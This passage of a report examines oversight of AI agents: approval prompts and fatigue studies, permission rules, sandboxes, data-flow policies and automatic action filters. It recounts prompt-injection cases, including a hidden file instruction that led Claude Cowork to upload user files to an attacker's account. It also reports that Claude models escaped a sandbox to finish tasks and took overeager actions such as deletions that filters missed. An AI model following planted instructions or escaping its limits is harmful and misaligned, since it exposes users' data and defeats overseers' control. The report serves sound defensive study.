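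All of this depends on d, the chance that someone notices an accident, which may be close to zero for some kinds of harm. Anthropic warns that when planted instructions have led an agent to send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. Such a leak is much easier to overlook than a deleted database. Providers may also lack the records they would need to detect harm. Anthropic cannot reliably connect separate requests on its public API into sessions, so it can miss harm that only becomes visible across several actions.

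How long a repair takes matters just as much. The company fixed Claude Code by changing an ordinary program, and it could describe the change exactly. Fixing a flaw in the model itself may require new training, and OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show that a newer model can be worse in some respects. In the meantime, a provider can block the behaviour with a filter, but this causes more false alarms.

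Learning from accidents is reasonable when the accidents are small. If an agent deletes a few users' scratch files, the provider can apologise, restore what it can and protect everyone else. But leaking a company's entire source code does so much harm that the provider needs to prevent it from happening even once.

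## Asking a person to approve each action

If a harm is too serious to learn from, someone has to stop the action before it runs. Coding agents started with the most direct method, the approval prompt. It protects users only if they notice the rare dangerous request among many harmless ones. The evidence suggests that most people don't, though they review some things, such as plans, more carefully.

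### How an approval prompt works

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read a project's files without asking, but it needs approval to change them or to run most commands. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to run a project's tests, and the user sees a short description, the exact command and four choices. She can allow the command once, allow it and not be asked about similar commands again, hand such decisions to an automatic filter, or refuse. If she refuses and gives a reason, the program passes the reason to the model and the agent continues.

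A user who asks not to see an approval question again creates a permission rule. Such a rule allows, refuses or requires approval for every action that matches a pattern. For a shell command, the program saves the rule and applies it in all later sessions on the same project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts because they were the simplest defence. Nobody had to work out in advance which commands were dangerous, since the user would decide each time. But this defence depends on the user reading the prompt, understanding the command and knowing what it will do on her computer.

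The company thought its users had the necessary expertise because most were developers, who can read shell commands and often install other people's code. It does not expect office workers to have it. Its example is a one-line command that deletes every temporary file in a folder, which a programmer can check at a glance but most other people cannot read.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) documents that even an expert cannot judge a command that runs a script if the approval prompt doesn't show the script's contents. Most commercial approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

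An action may look safe to the person approving it because the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request gives the user a reason to refuse.

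Consumer browsing agents usually ask for approval at fewer points, mainly before making a purchase or sending a message. Most people can judge these requests without technical knowledge, but they may have little control over when the agent asks. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permission rules for the browser.

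### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in two earlier posts that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It concludes that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests carelessly. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve nearly all of them, and someone who approves 97% could be refusing exactly the 3% that are harmful. The automatic reviewer in Codex isn't subject to fatigue, and it refused only seven of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot.

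The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user may reject a plan when she wants a different design or has changed her mind, but she has little reason to refuse a harmless command. The 39% is good evidence that people read plans, since it is hard to object to something without reading it, but it does not show how often they would notice a dangerous step.

### The study of 1,053 testers

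To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and Anthropic recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

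Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the filter that did better, and decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. With a sample this large, chance could account for an error of only about two percentage points, but nobody knows how much the result would change on real projects.

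The fall from 17% to 5% fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the fall. Fatigue within the session also cannot fully explain the misses, because even the testers who saw the dangerous command early missed it about 83% of the time. They may have been used to clicking through prompts in other work, or expected nothing bad to happen in a test.

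Programmers' own accounts are more flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time.

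People may not know how carefully they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, partly because they ran only generic checks. The experiment tested how people review finished work, not how they respond to approval prompts, but it gives a reason to doubt the 47.7% figure.

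Security researchers saw similar behaviour long before coding agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screens on which Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation, and only 3% of respondents to an online survey answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android users saw such a screen once per app, whereas Claude Code may ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. More encouragingly, later research on browser warnings found that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it.

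### Better prompts

People did much better in an experiment with fewer, plainer prompts. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.7% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

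Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, so nobody had time to become very tired. Actions the user hadn't asked for were also common, and a person who has just refused two of them will probably read the next prompt closely. In real use, nearly every action is harmless, so people rarely get that reminder to pay attention.

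The unrequested actions in Yan's study were also milder than a clearly dangerous command. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who understands what the phone call involves and agrees to it has authorised it, so not all of the 40.3% were mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues tested more directly whether better information helps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval prompt, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

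| What the prompt showed | Miss rate | False-block rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

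In the invoice example, the last version of the prompt showed the reviewer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This version had the lowest miss rate, but its advantage over the plain log, 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, could be due to chance. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people more facts. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

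The better prompts also took twice as long to answer. At 100 prompts a day, a user would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. A user who performed like the volunteers would also refuse more of the harmless requests and still approve about a quarter of the unsafe ones. Few people are likely to keep answering these prompts when they can switch them off.

### How users escape the prompts

One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users could not give the agent a large task and walk away under its original default, which required approval for every file change and shell command. Users can avoid these interruptions by writing permission rules that cover many commands at once, or by turning the checks off.

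By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking first, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow almost anything. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written, so the user has in effect approved actions without knowing what they will be.

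Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules, such as one for "python", that allow almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. The total share of active users with such broad rules is nearly half if the percentages cover everyone, and about a quarter if they cover only those who have written a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks turned off.

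A count that did not rely on Anthropic's data also found many broad rules. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects. In 14.5% of them, the agent could run any Python program without asking, and in 22.2% it could use the standard file-deletion command without restriction. Only 1.1% contained any rule that refused an action. Developers normally keep these files private, so the sample may over-represent careless developers, and UpGuard has an interest in finding risks.

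People who build agents take the same shortcuts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let all commands beginning with "python" run without approval. One settings file always allowed a command that started a second agent with its checks turned off.

How much harm these shortcuts cause is less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information (a few cases involved both). The 80 are about 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off. The comparison is crude because the figures cover different users and people may turn the checks off for longer tasks. Still, the reports do not show that removing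 the prompts greatly increases the risk, and one would not expect a large increase if most people were approving everything anyway.

Providers can make users less tempted to turn off approval prompts by showing fewer of them. For example, Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84% by letting Claude Code run commands freely inside a sandbox. Users still have to judge the remaining prompts well.

### The case for human approval

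An agent can ask less often if the user approves a plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin does this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people take plan approval seriously. A plan also shows what the agent is working toward, which may not be clear from individual commands.

A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. In the folder-tidying test by Qu and colleagues, a plan to "remove outdated files" would have looked fine, even though one of the old-looking files was a vital backup. The agent may write the plan before opening the folder, so the user has no way of knowing that the backup matters.

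Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, while the most experienced do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

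Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine in ten turns still pass without an interruption. Interrupting is useful when an agent goes wrong gradually, for example by editing files unrelated to the task. It is much less useful against a single command that deletes a database, because the command may finish before anyone reacts. The user also has to be watching, which is difficult when she is running several agents.

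Careful approval is most valuable when one action could do great damage and the person has time to investigate it. When Anthropic introduced its filter, it wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action. In August, the company still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand.

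Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. People must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An amendment this July set the start dates for the Act's high-risk duties at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many researchers now recommend keeping human approval for selected actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks and proposes checkpoints that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests deciding separately how to handle money transfers, deletions, passwords and messages to outsiders.

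Asking about fewer actions can be safer than asking about all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, but it did not test human participants. Figures from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose a fresh user catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one catches 5%. If the program asks about everything, the user soon tires and catches 5%. If it asks only about actions that look risky, she stays fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous commands it shows her, but none of the others. Asking selectively is therefore better if the selection includes more than about 30% of the dangerous commands (0.05/0.17 ≈ 0.29). Even a perfect selection would raise her catch rate only to 17% unless the prompts also improved.

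Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that people who see fewer prompts pay more attention to each one. A second group of 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. Yan did not assign all of them at random, and the prompts they saw depended on their own rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

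## Limiting what an agent can reach

An access limit keeps an agent away from certain files, programs, accounts or network addresses, whatever the agent is trying to do. If a computer cannot connect to an attacker's server, the agent cannot send private files there, even if it makes a mistake, an attacker hijacks it or a tired user clicks "yes". Anthropic calls this approach containment and contrasts it with supervision of the agent's behaviour by a person or a model. A supervisor sometimes misjudges an action, while a correctly built limit blocks every action outside the boundary, including harmless ones. It does not stop harmful actions inside the boundary.

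Most coding agents combine limits with supervision. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of slides for a UT Austin course, distinguishes limits ("what can it touch?") from supervision ("when must it ask?") and advises students to configure each deliberately.

### Permission rules

A permission rule can refuse an action outright or send it to the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks for a matching rule that refuses the action, then for one that requires approval, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match it finds. A narrow permission therefore cannot make an exception to a broad refusal. If a company refuses all commands that begin with "aws", which control Amazon's cloud services, Claude Code will refuse even a harmless "aws" command that lists stored files, whether or not a developer has allowed it.

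This order lets an organisation set limits that its staff cannot loosen. Anthropic's Claude Code merges the rules from a user's own settings with those of the project, and a refusal in either set overrides an approval in the other. A company can also add a hook, a program that inspects each request before the rules apply. A hook can refuse a request, but if it approves one, Claude Code still checks the rules that refuse requests and those that require the user's approval.

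Docker uses a different order. Its *Permissions* documentation puts rules that refuse a command first, then rules that allow it, then rules that require the user's approval. If a command matches both a rule that allows it and a rule that requires approval, Claude Code asks the user, while Docker runs the command. Someone who copied rules from Claude Code to Docker could lose an approval prompt without noticing.

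The program enforces these rules, so an instruction planted in a web page cannot change them. But a rule for shell commands only compares text. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not match the same upload written another way. Claude Code allows for some variations, for example by splitting a chain of commands and checking each part, but Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. The rules also do not control what a program does once it is running. A rule can stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening the user's private keys, but a program that Claude starts from the shell may still be able to read them.

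The instructor of the UT Austin course shows students a personal settings file that allows every shell command except about 20 that are well known for causing disasters. The slides warn students not to start with these settings. The instructor relies mainly on habits, such as keeping copies of all important work on a server and reviewing every change.

### Sandboxes on the user's machine

An operating-system sandbox can block an action however the command is phrased, because every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or make a connection. The limits also apply to any other programs the command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code uses this protection, through the tools Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux.

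When the agent requests a command, Claude Code starts it inside the sandbox. The command can change files only in the project's folder. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network traffic. The proxy forwards requests to destinations on a permitted list and prompts the user about new ones.

Limits on network access and file access are both necessary. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the user's keys to an attacker, and an agent that could change any file could alter the system around the sandbox and so give itself network access.

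The 84% cut in approval prompts comes from Anthropic's internal use of this sandbox. It measures how much less often staff at a software company were interrupted, not how much harm the sandbox prevents.

The sandbox has two practical weaknesses. One is that users have to turn it on themselves, according to UT Austin. The other is that a part of Claude Code that runs outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can get a command to run without those limits. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

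### Containers, virtual machines and Codex's defaults

Anthropic built a different kind of boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent needs and how well its users can judge a command. Claude Code, which is for developers, uses a local sandbox. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container gives a program its own files and processes without imitating a whole computer. The files last only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's machine, so the remaining danger is mostly to Anthropic and its other customers if code escapes from the container. The drawback is that the agent cannot work on files on the user's computer.

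Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, does need those files, but Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to understand shell commands. Cowork therefore runs commands on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only a folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Access to a folder can be read-only, full, or full except for deletion.

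The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, while commands still run inside it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the limits on files and network still apply to the commands. It also moved out some connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, so administrators now have to decide which of these to trust.

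OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex. On a user's own computer, the sandbox is on, the network is off, and the agent can write only in the project's folder and temporary folders. Within the project, Codex protects the version history and its own settings. Unless someone approves a command outside the sandbox, an agent that damages the project's files cannot also destroy the history needed to restore them or edit the settings to loosen its own limits. If a folder has no version history, Codex recommends read-only access.

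| Design | Where commands run | What they can change by default | What the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files | Nothing about individual commands |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | The user's machine | The project's folder | Whether a command may go beyond the limits |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folder the user shares | Which folder and connectors to add |
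| Codex, local | The user's machine | The project's folder, except protected parts | Whether a command may write elsewhere or use the network |
| Codex, cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | Files in the container | Whether the agent gets internet access |

The designs that require the least user involvement also give the agent the least access or have the most overhead. A virtual machine has to boot like a computer, while a local sandbox adds little delay. Codex and Claude Code have similarly built local sandboxes. The main difference is that Codex's is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

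### Permitted destinations and credentials

Few agents can work without any network access, so administrators list the destinations an agent may reach. In Codex, the user can turn on a proxy that blocks every destination until someone allows it, and a rule blocking a destination always overrides one allowing it. The list for OpenAI's own staff permits OpenAI's websites and a Microsoft login page, blocks a public site for sharing text, and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses (OpenAI, 2026).

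An attacker can still steal data through a permitted destination. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, which also let customers upload files. An outside researcher reported that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy checked only the destination, which was permitted, so it allowed the upload.

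Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination means permitting everything a program can do there. It replaced the check with one that accepts a request only if the request carries the session's own access token, so the attacker's key no longer works. This fix suits a service that Anthropic runs, but a company that permits an outside service, such as a file store or a code-sharing site, would need its own way to tell its account from a stranger's.

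Credentials, the passwords and keys that prove who a user is, need limits too. The safest place for them is outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, for example, the agent receives a credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the right branch of the project, then adds the real credential and forwards the upload. Cowork gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's login. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

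An attacker who takes over such an agent cannot steal the real credential but can still use whatever access the limited one provides. If the agent may upload to one branch, the attacker can upload harmful code there. The narrower the credential, the less damage an attacker can do, but someone has to decide the minimum access the task requires.

### The phishing exercise

Anthropic's main evidence that limits on what an agent can reach can stop attacks that supervision cannot is its phishing exercise of February 2026. Claude sent an employee's cloud passwords to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the request himself, Anthropic's other defences had nothing unusual to detect. The company notes that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

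Blocking the connection to the unknown address would have prevented the theft, and so would blocking access to the folder with the passwords. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project by default, so under the standard settings only the first limit would have prevented the theft. This conclusion is based on how the limit works rather than on a second round of tests.

Anthropic says that *only* such limits hold in this situation, which seems slightly too strong. A filter could block commands that send passwords to strangers, even when the user requests them. Codex's automatic reviewer, for instance, has a policy of blocking critical-risk actions outright. But such a filter would have to detect every command that sends passwords, whereas a network limit only has to check whether the address is on the list.

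### When the limits failed

Anthropic's account of its own failures suggests that the boundary is rarely the weakest part. The standard tools for isolating programs, which attackers have been testing for years, held up in all its products. The mistakes were in the software Anthropic built around those tools, such as the proxy that let data out of Cowork.

Claude Code also had vulnerabilities of this kind, in which it ran a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project, and so before the limit applied. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project folder with the same suspicion as a request from the internet, even though the folder is on the user's own disk.

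Isolation can also get in the way of other defences. Many companies install security software on every computer to watch for suspicious activity. When they tried Cowork, this software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity, but only afterwards. A company that needs live monitoring has to choose between seeing everything the agent does and confining it more tightly.

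### Written policies that check each action

A sandbox treats all files in a folder alike and all uploads to a permitted site alike. Researchers have developed policy languages that allow finer distinctions. An administrator uses the language to write rules about what actions do, and a program checks each action against them. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one such language, AgentSpec, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a means of enforcement. For example, if the agent is about to send an email (the trigger) and the recipient works outside the company (the condition), the program might ask the user whether to send it (the enforcement).

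A rule about a single action can miss harm that takes several steps. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a system that also keeps track of where data has gone. In their main example, a company lets an agent use a confidential inventory of its servers and upload harmless status reports to a code-sharing site, but the inventory must not leave. Each file has a label, either Public or Sensitive. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. A simplified policy needs only one rule:

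upload(file, destination): allow if label(file) = Public, otherwise refuse.

Copying a file also copies its label. The agent then takes three steps.

| Step | Label of the report before | Decision | Label of the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

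The agent uses the same command for the first and third steps, so a rule based only on the command would have to allow both or refuse both. Copying the inventory through several temporary files would not help the agent, because the label would follow each copy.

Tether runs a command in a disposable layer on top of the computer's files, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds any outgoing network traffic at a proxy. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This lets Tether evaluate a program by its effects, even when the command doesn't show what the program contains.

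Tether cannot track what a program does with the data it reads, so if a program reads a Sensitive file and then writes another, Tether marks the second file Sensitive even if no data passed between them. A fuller version of the policy also labels the agent's working memory. Once the agent itself has read the inventory, its memory becomes Sensitive too, and Tether blocks it from uploading even the harmless report to the code-sharing site. The user in the example wanted the agent to both read the inventory and upload reports, so she would have to use a separate session for the reports or make an exception to the rule.

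In *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action. A document may suggest sending a report to a certain address, but it cannot authorise the agent to do so. The system describes each action by its type, target, expected effect and source, and compares it with what the task permits. It then estimates the risk, and may refuse a permitted action or run it in isolation if the estimate is high. An unauthorised action remains unacceptable however low its estimated risk.

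### Protection, lost usefulness and delay

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two collections of tasks, AgentTrap and DTAP-150, each containing attacks and 50 harmless tasks. The table shows four of their eight comparisons.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
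| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |

The loss of usefulness was at most four percentage points on AgentTrap, or two tasks out of 50, but between 11 and 18 points on DTAP-150, which has more specialised tasks in fields including finance, law and telecoms. In one AgentTrap attack, planted material was meant to make the agent produce a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading the list of suppliers, and the agent never produced a ranking. This counts as a successful defence, but an honest user who wanted a ranking might also have got nothing.

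Most of the protection came from enforcement. When Qin and colleagues only wrote the policy into GPT-5.4-mini's instructions, the share of DTAP-150 attacks that succeeded fell from 22% to 17%. When a separate program enforced the policy, that share fell to 4%. Enforcement also caused all of the loss in usefulness, since the model completed as many harmless tasks as before when the policy was only in its instructions.

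Sistla and colleagues report that Tether blocked all 344 attacks in their main test and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. Claude Code's automatic filter caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When the researchers gave the filter their policy in writing, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless sessions, fewer than Tether, but its share of attacks caught fell to 89.2%.

The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, got the perfect score on sessions they had chosen because Tether could trace every action. They excluded sessions that involved databases or programs left running in the background, although a stricter policy can block these altogether. They also refined their policy by running it on benchmark sessions, which probably made it fit the test better than it would fit a new workplace. Finally, rules about the movement of data can't detect harm that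 depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that the harm is of this kind in 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other.

They proved mathematically that their policy never lets data labelled Secret leave the local network, however many steps the agent takes. The proof assumes that Tether correctly recognises what each command did. When they told an agent to look for ways around an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded. None succeeded after they fixed the gaps over three versions. A gap in a program like this has a definite cause that engineers can remove, but a model that misjudges one action may still misjudge a similar one after it is corrected.

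The delay from each check can be small. The median was 12.4 milliseconds in He and Yu's system for controlling cloud services, and they cite 53 milliseconds for another system, the Open Agent Passport. At 53 milliseconds each, a hundred checks take about five seconds, while volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues needed a median of at least 16 seconds for a single approval prompt. Tether is slower because it records every request a program makes to the operating system. Sistla and colleagues say this recording significantly slowed their experiments, and they suggest faster tools for it.

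### Do limits scale best?

Limits scale very well with the number of actions, because a list of permitted connections works as well for the billionth connection as for the first. Deciding what to permit takes time, however. Suppose an administrator spends 20 hours a year on the limits for one workplace. If the agents there take a million actions a year, this amounts to 0.07 seconds of work per action. For a freelancer whose agent takes 10,000 actions a year, it is about seven seconds per action, and few freelancers would put in the 20 hours.

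The work also grows with the variety of tasks. Sistla and colleagues used a policy with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and they still had to adjust the labels and permitted destinations for each task. They point out that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an earlier system of access rules for Linux. They had a language model draft and revise their rules, which should make the work faster, but someone still has to know which of a company's files are confidential.

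Policies also need upkeep. Anthropic warns that an online tool can change its behaviour after a company has approved it, so a limit may end up allowing more than its author intended. AIRGuard needs another kind of maintenance, because engineers have to connect it separately to each type of agent it protects.

A provider can avoid most of this work by giving everyone the same strict defaults, as OpenAI does with Codex, but the defaults only help if people keep them. The UT Austin course gives students a Codex configuration with network access turned on, because they could not install software without it. The students need access to only a few sites that distribute software, but the course uses the simplest setting. According to OpenAI's documentation, that setting allows unrestricted connections to the internet unless a user also turns on the separate proxy.

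Tether also raises false alarms. Because real attacks are rare, most of its blocks in real use would be wrong, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge. In their test, Tether blocked 74 harmless sessions. Of these, 50 involved changes to protected files that nobody had requested, and seven involved unlisted websites. Users might welcome some of those blocks. The other 17 came from innocent actions such as searching a whole computer for a word, which also opens confidential files.

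The most serious objection to limiting an agent's access is that the agent needs access to valuable things to do useful work. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. Such access is now routine there because it makes developers more productive. Each new connector also widens an agent's reach, and no sandbox around the user's computer can limit what the agent does in an online account it has permission to use.

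Limits on access are most effective against harmful actions that no legitimate task requires, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, and much less effective when the harmful action and the useful one need the same access. In the folder-tidying test by Qu and colleagues, three of the four agents deleted a backup in the folder they were supposed to tidy. A sandbox around that folder would not have stopped them. An administrator could have forbidden all deletions there, but then the agents could not have removed the rubbish either.

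## Automatic filters that check each action before it runs

An action filter uses a second language model, instead of a person, to check each action before it runs. A sandbox cannot distinguish a junk file from the only copy of a live system's passwords, and a person who could may click "yes" without looking. The model does not get tired, and it can allow a command in one session and block the same command in another, depending on the context. It can also block safe actions or allow harmful ones.

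Anthropic and OpenAI have each published the design of such a filter. Auto mode in Claude Code checks most shell commands, while Auto-review in Codex checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary.

### Which actions auto mode checks

Claude Code sorts actions before it calls the second model. According to Anthropic, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, since routine coding would otherwise have to wait for the filter. The filter checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

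The user's own permission rules still come first. Rules that refuse an action or require approval work as before, and a narrow rule that allows one command, such as a code formatter, lets that command skip the filter. But Claude Code sets aside very broad rules, such as the common one that allows every Python command, because they would keep the most damaging commands from reaching the filter. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. A narrow rule can also let a harmful command through if its author did not foresee every way of completing the command, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the filter, though this adds delay.

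### The quick check and the second look

In the quick check, the model answers only "yes" or "no", without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the model clears the action, the action runs. If the model flags it, the same model receives the same text again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Since most of the text is identical, the provider can reuse work from the first check, so the second takes less computation than a fresh check would. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published this design.

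Anthropic found that the quick check flags 8.5% of harmless actions, or 850 in every 10,000. The second look clears 810 of those and blocks the other 40, which is 0.4% of all harmless actions. The model therefore has to reason about only about one harmless action in twelve, and the agent runs into 40 needless blocks instead of 850.

Of the actions the quick check flagged, the second check clears about 95% of the harmless ones but also about 11% of the harmful ones. This raises the miss rate on the 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate after both checks could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (a 95% interval).

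Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the filter misread what the user had consented to. In one example, the user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the filter treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the filter treated that approval as permission for later actions too. Anthropic tried rewording the filter's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

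### What the filter receives

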